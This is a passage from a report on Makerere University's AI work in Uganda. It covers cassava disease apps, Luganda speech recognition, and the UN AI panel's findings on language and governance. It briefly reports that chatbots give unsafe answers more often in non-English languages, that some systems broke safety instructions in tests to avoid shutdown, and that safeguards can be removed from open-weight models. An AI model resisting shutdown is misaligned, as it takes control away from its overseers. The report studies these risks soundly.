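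Farmers also wrote down what they thought was wrong with the plant, and experts reviewed some of the images. Farmers and experts both diagnosed 7,491 images and agreed on about 60 percent of them. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Mutembesa and colleagues published.

| Problem | Cases, according to experts | Share of these that farmers named correctly | Share of farmers' diagnoses that experts confirmed |
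|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 4,288 | 72% | 87% |
| Bacterial blight | 1,518 | 43% | 62% |
| Green mite | 835 | 27% | 32% |
| Brown streak disease | 811 | 71% | 28% |

These results make a good case for some kind of diagnostic help. Trained farmers still missed nearly three in four cases of green mite, and most of the plants they thought had brown streak disease had something else. The results do not show whether the app did better, because Mutembesa and colleagues compared the experts with the farmers and left the details of the app's classifier to another paper.

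The experts' answers are also an imperfect standard. *iCassava 2019*, a public competition, used photographs from about 200 Ugandan farmers. The accompanying paper, *iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge* (2019), notes that experts often disagree about the same plant. The labels also recorded only the most significant disease on each leaf, so a model trained on them could overlook a second one.

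### Do people use the results?

In an undated statement for the A+ Alliance, a network concerned with feminist AI, Nakatumba-Nabende wrote that Ugandan smallholders use machine learning models to diagnose crop disease early in the field. The 2018 trial partly supports this, since 175 farmers had the app on their phones. But the 87,000 images are a poor measure of how useful they found it, because the project paid for uploads. A farmer earned 5,000 shillings (about $1.40) for the first 20 images, and the rate rose with further batches. A few people were soon sending more than 2,500 images a week, and the team changed the payment rules four times to limit the cost. Uploads fell as the budget ran out and the project neared its end.

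Mutembesa and colleagues report several problems, almost none of which a more accurate model would have solved. Each training centre had one day to cover cassava diseases, the phone and the app. Three quarters of the farmers had not used a smartphone before, and their calls for help were usually about the phone itself or buying airtime and data. The support team ran short of staff and money. In the north, a long dry season made it hard to tell sick plants from healthy ones.

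The app's question service is the best evidence for starting from users' problems. Farmers had asked for more feedback, so the team added a way to put questions to agricultural experts. It became so popular, Nakatumba-Nabende writes, that the experts could not keep up. The lab then built a system that matches a new question with earlier ones and returns an expert's earlier answer, though farmers can ask a person instead. When the team found that some farmers were uncomfortable in English, it added Luganda speech recognition, which gave the work on language data a clear practical use.

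In her 2024 article, she describes the voice service as part of the app but also says the team still planned to release an updated version. A partnership with Gudie Leisure Farm, a social enterprise, was meant to bring in more young farmers. She gives no number of regular users, and none of these accounts measures whether farmers lost fewer crops, earned more or used less pesticide.

A separate project in Uganda found similar demand and similar difficulties. Farm Radio International's *Using automatic speech recognition to transcribe voice messages from African farmers* (2024) reports that one radio episode could bring in around 17,000 voice messages over two days, far more than staff could transcribe. The organisation's Luganda recogniser was not yet in use in any project. In *Longa, automated speech recognition for Bantu languages*, Benavente and Jimenez describe what appears to be the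 same tool in a test with real callers. They write that it transcribed Luganda well, though they give no error rate, and that it had trouble with background noise and was less reliable for women.

Some of these obstacles depend on the choice of device. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes services in Kenya that farmers use by calling, without a smartphone or an app. A bean grower asks in Swahili when to plant; the software transcribes and translates the question, checks the weather forecast, and uses a language model to find the relevant advice. Makerere's method of reusing experts' answers is less flexible but carries less risk of invented advice. Farmers do need a smartphone to take photographs for diagnosis, but it doesn't have to be online. The Nordic Africa Institute (2024) describes another crop-diagnosis app that works without a connection,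 with a Luganda version in development.

Plant breeders may be easier to serve than farmers because they are a small, trained group who already score plants for damage by eye. The lab also has grants for work on cassava and sweet potato breeding. *Machine Learning for Detection and Severity Estimation of Sweetpotato Weevil Damage* (2026), from Makerere, presents software that scores insect damage from images to help breeders identify resistant varieties faster. Farmers could then benefit from resistant sweet potatoes without using AI themselves, although breeding and distributing a new variety takes years.

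## Responsible AI and Africa's part in governing it

Nakatumba-Nabende's third position is that African institutions must be ready to govern AI and should help assess it. Much of what she has said about this comes from short remarks at public events, so it is less detailed than her work on languages and crops.

### Her public statements

In her undated statement for the A+ Alliance, she ties fairness to the early stages of a project, when researchers collect and prepare data. She writes that the data must be "unbiased and non-discriminatory" for people to build fair models with it.

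Her lab's results partly support this. The early radio recogniser that did so badly with women's voices was trained mostly on men's, and the obvious remedy is to record more women. But better recordings would not remove every kind of unfairness. Luganda uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so software translating into English has to pick one. If it picks "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, the cause is probably English training text collected outside Kampala.

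In April 2025 Nakatumba-Nabende spoke on a panel about AI, misinformation and democracy at the Kampala Geopolitics Conference. Atukunda (2025), in *Reclaiming the Narrative*, reports that she asked whether Africa was technologically and legally ready for AI, and whether its regulators were prepared for such fast growth. She said young Africans were already using AI and social media to press for their rights, and the older generation had to catch up and prepare the institutions. "We're afraid of being left behind", she said, adding that electricity and internet problems made new technology harder to adopt. In Atukunda's account, she mostly raised questions rather than making proposals, and did not name any law or regulator she wanted.

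That August in Nairobi, she joined a keynote panel on AI at Wikimania, the yearly conference of the movement behind Wikipedia. The four speakers included Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist who works on African languages. According to Wikimania's *Dr. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende* (2025), the theme was how the movement should respond to technological change and help shape it.

The UN appointed Nakatumba-Nabende to its AI panel in February 2026. In IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*, she called the appointment an opportunity "to bring scientific evidence from the Global South" on how people develop and govern AI.

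She made her statement about the three pillars of AI work (data, computing and skills) a month later, on 13 March, at the opening of Uganda's National AI Research Cloud. She said the cloud addressed the computing pillar. It consists of storage for research datasets and servers with graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train most AI models. Its first users are students, young professionals and company founders in the AI Innovation Academy, a training programme, and the organisers hope to open the cloud later to government and to universities across the country. RENU, which provides the servers, does not say how many processors they have, so it is hard to judge how large a model Ugandans could train on them.

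Progress on law and regulation has been slower. Days before the Kampala panel, a Ugandan minister said a national AI strategy was in its final stages (Musenze, 2025, *Uganda calls for inclusive AI policies at Kigali Global Summit*). In June 2026, Uganda and UNESCO validated an assessment of how prepared the country is to adopt and govern AI (Katusiime, 2026, *AI@70*). A month later, the government was still describing the steps it was taking to develop policies and rules. Uganda has had a data protection law since 2019, which covers some of the issues, but her question about legal readiness was fair and remains open.

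### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its job is to set out what the evidence shows and where scientists disagree, without telling governments what to do. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the technology news site ITWeb, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for a term that ends on 11 February 2029.

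The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, answered that those countries needed a fair say in how the world governs AI.

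The Panel has no power to regulate, which weakens the American objection. It may still have influence, because its reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss rules. Its members also go slightly beyond description, writing that "proactive investment is needed" to include more languages and cultures.

The members' independence is another concern. Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank, and other members work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity.

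Eight of the members come from African countries, a proportion close to Africa's share of the world's population. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists three of the eight at universities in the United States, Switzerland and Canada, and another at a Microsoft lab in Kenya. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre at home. Only Nakatumba-Nabende and Marivate hold their main listed posts at African universities, which means that few other members can speak from daily work at one.

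### What the Panel found about languages and capacity

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Nakatumba-Nabende is one of the report's 40 authors, but the report includes a disclaimer that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Its findings therefore count as evidence for or against her position, but they are not her own statements.

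People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also estimates that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion. Both figures come from research co-written by Anna Korhonen of Cambridge, a Panel member.

Research on AI's effects is just as uneven. Most of it comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and economic studies focus on large firms and formal jobs. The Panel cites a study from the United States, where employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The two results cover different groups of workers, so they are not directly comparable. But if findings from the United States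 may not apply in Denmark, it is not safe to assume that they apply in Uganda, where many people grow food for themselves or work without a contract.

The Panel argues that access to AI is only part of the divide between countries. A government also needs computing infrastructure, trained people, and officials who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. UN trade researchers found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

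Computing power is the most concentrated resource. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent. Uganda's delegation told the Geneva meeting that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Uganda Champions Inclusive Global AI Governance at UN Dialogue*. The delegation welcomed the Panel's report but asked that it draw more on research from the Global South. The report cites some, including an evaluation of a chatbot for community health workers in Rwanda. Nakatumba-Nabende said she wanted to bring more such evidence.

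### Are AI systems less safe in low-resource languages?

The Panel writes that AI models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English, and that protections against misuse may not fit local habits. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. If the Panel is right, local testing is urgent. It cites two studies for these claims, but neither quite tests the one about unsafe outputs.

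Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, gave four chatbots 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered 14 kinds of problem, such as insults, crime and self-harm. These are some of the shares of answers judged unsafe:

| Language | ChatGPT | Average of the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| French | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| Arabic | 9.2% | 27.7% |
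| Hindi | 18.3% | 33.8% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 47.0% |
| Average of the nine languages other than English | 15.9% | 22.9% |

The gap is large, but the tested languages are among the most widely spoken in the world, and Wang and colleagues say they are not low-resource in the real world. The researchers chose them partly because chatbots could already converse in them. The test included French and Arabic, which are common in Africa, but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. The models date from 2023, and companies have since replaced them.

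The marking was also imperfect. Google Translate turned the answers into English, ChatGPT judged them, and human reviewers found 88.5 percent of the judgments correct. Bad translations may have made some harmless answers look unsafe, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for Bengali.

Wang and colleagues also found that unsafe answers in languages other than English fell by 42 percent when they told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. This suggests that a company can improve safety without collecting much local data. The instruction worked best in Russian, which also translated best from English, so it would probably help less in Acholi or Lugbara, where general models have been much weaker.

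The other study does cover African languages, but it is about translation. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 English medical sentences into both Amharic, widely spoken in Ethiopia, and Tigrinya, widely spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Native speakers and a doctor then rated how dangerous each mistake was. In Tigrinya, the software repeatedly turned "antibiotics" into "insecticide". In another case, it dropped the "non" from an instruction not to put weight on an injury, which reversed the advice.

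In both languages, more than 17 percent of the mistranslated messages to patients carried a high clinical risk. Nigatu and colleagues deliberately included sentences that the software had garbled in a trial run, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. Their results show that poor language technology can hurt people even when nobody misuses it, but don't show whether a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request in Tigrinya.

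The Panel's claim is plausible, because developers have done most of their safety work in English. But someone still has to test it in Luganda or Acholi on current models, with native speakers judging the answers. Makerere has the linguists for this, and testing would need far less computing power than training a model.

### Readiness and the fear of regulation

David Gonahasa, an official at Uganda's science ministry who sat on the Kampala panel with Nakatumba-Nabende, worried instead that people were calling AI evil because they did not understand it, as he said people did with other things in African folklore. He wanted rules based on "accurate, local information, not imported benchmarks", and feared that Africa would miss AI's commercial opportunities.

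The case for preparing institutions early is that Ugandans already use AI systems that companies abroad built and tested. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, told the same panel that the biggest problem was a "detection gap", because technologies often hide the traces of what went wrong. A country cannot regulate harm without people who can find it, whatever laws it has. The moderator of a 2025 session on African readiness said that weak governance can itself deepen technological dependence, according to IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025).

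There are also good reasons for Gonahasa's position. Rules copied from Europe or the United States may address products that few Ugandans use and miss mobile money fraud. They also cost money to follow, and a large company can absorb that cost more easily than a university lab or a new business. A government that regulates out of fear may block useful tools before anyone has measured the danger.

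The two speakers differ less than this suggests. Nakatumba-Nabende asked whether the legal and regulatory environment was prepared, which is compatible with light rules, and Gonahasa did not argue for having none. Both positions need local evidence. The remaining disagreement is about what to do before that evidence exists, and Atukunda does not report Nakatumba-Nabende's answer.

Rejecting foreign standards altogether would also be awkward for Uganda. Its minister Alioni Yorke Odria said in Geneva that the country had come to help write the rules, not to receive them. But he also asked for global standards that would let other countries recognise technology built in Uganda. A Kampala company that wants to sell abroad will have to meet benchmarks set elsewhere, so Uganda has an interest in influencing them early.

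### Exclusion and catastrophic risk

Members of the Panel differ on which dangers they put first. Bissyandé has said that "AI governance without the Global South is incomplete governance", and AI4D (2026) quotes his promise to push for assessments that centre on life in developing countries. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI.

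The Panel's summary includes both concerns. It warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". AI could help unskilled people do serious harm with biotechnology or cyberattacks, it says, and nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

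In September 2026 members discussed how to talk about such risks at an event in New York. A former Anthropic employee had just said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist who is the other co-chair, objected to a debate with only two positions, that killer robots are coming or that nothing matters. Bengio was still concerned about the risks, but he criticised the shouting and called for a rational global discussion that includes how severe the risks are. He wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

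People who put exclusion first can point to harm that is already happening and that governments can act on now. Tombe (2026) argues in *Priorities for Africa* that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms and has little infrastructure or influence, and that global rules will not be enough without stronger regional and national ones. On this view, a debate about superintelligence could use up the little attention African governments get.

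The argument for putting catastrophic risk first is that some mistakes cannot be undone, so waiting for firm evidence may mean acting too late. A disaster that began in an American or Chinese laboratory would also reach countries that had no say in it, which gives them their own reason to care about the issue. Tombe calls questions about superintelligence "hypothetical yet serious".

The same measures, such as independent testing and more trained regulators, often address both concerns. The two conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Sunbird AI could build its Ugandan models because a Chinese company had released Qwen with open weights. But a developer who releases a model's weights cannot monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Limits on future releases might reduce the danger from very capable models, but they would also take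 away one of the few affordable ways for African teams to build their own.

Nakatumba-Nabende was not among the members quoted in September. Her remarks have been about data, readiness and evidence from the Global South, and her seat on the Panel does not show what she thinks about catastrophic risk.

### Local AI and outside money

She argues for African-led AI, but foreign donors and companies pay for much of the work. At a roundtable in February 2026, Ambassador Philip Thigo described the outcomes Africa should avoid, which Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) lists as AI that creates dependency instead of capacity, and AI that extracts African data while the value goes elsewhere.

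Makerere is open to this criticism, because a funder can influence research by choosing which proposals to pay for. Open data makes the question harder, because Meta could train its MMS speech model on the Common Voice volunteers' Luganda recordings without paying them, though Luganda speakers may get better software as a result. The wider discussion also depends on outside support. Germany's development ministry hosted the 2025 session on African readiness, and three of the Panel's eight African members, including Nakatumba-Nabende, lead labs in the Canadian and British AI4D programme.

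The reply is that African researchers can direct work that others fund. United Nations University's *Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI that Works for All* presents the work of Georgina Curto, who argues that grassroots AI communities across Africa already produce locally driven and more inclusive technology. Bissyandé says that his AI4D-funded centre in Burkina Faso shows the value of investing in local talent. Makerere's record also gives the reply some support. Ugandan researchers decided to listen to farm radio and to add Luganda to a crop app because farmers needed it, and in the WAXAL speech project the African partners kept ownership of the data. Without grants, the lab would probably have been smaller or would not have existed.

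Ugandan public money is one way to reduce the dependence. A science secretariat in the president's office funds the AI Innovation Academy, which includes the National AI Research Cloud. The cloud also lets researchers store their data inside the country. But state funding can bring its own pressures. A lab that relied on the president's office might hesitate to study government surveillance or false claims by officials, although nothing in RENU's account suggests that this has happened.

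The funder's nationality matters less than whether the local team can choose its own problems, control its data and carry on when a grant ends. Makerere does fairly well on the first two but looks vulnerable on the third, because every grant with a listed end date in the college's 2025 list was due to finish by December 2026. IDRC gives its own project a longer term, and the lab may have won new money since. But a programme that needs new funding every two or three years will struggle to keep the staff who can test and govern AI.
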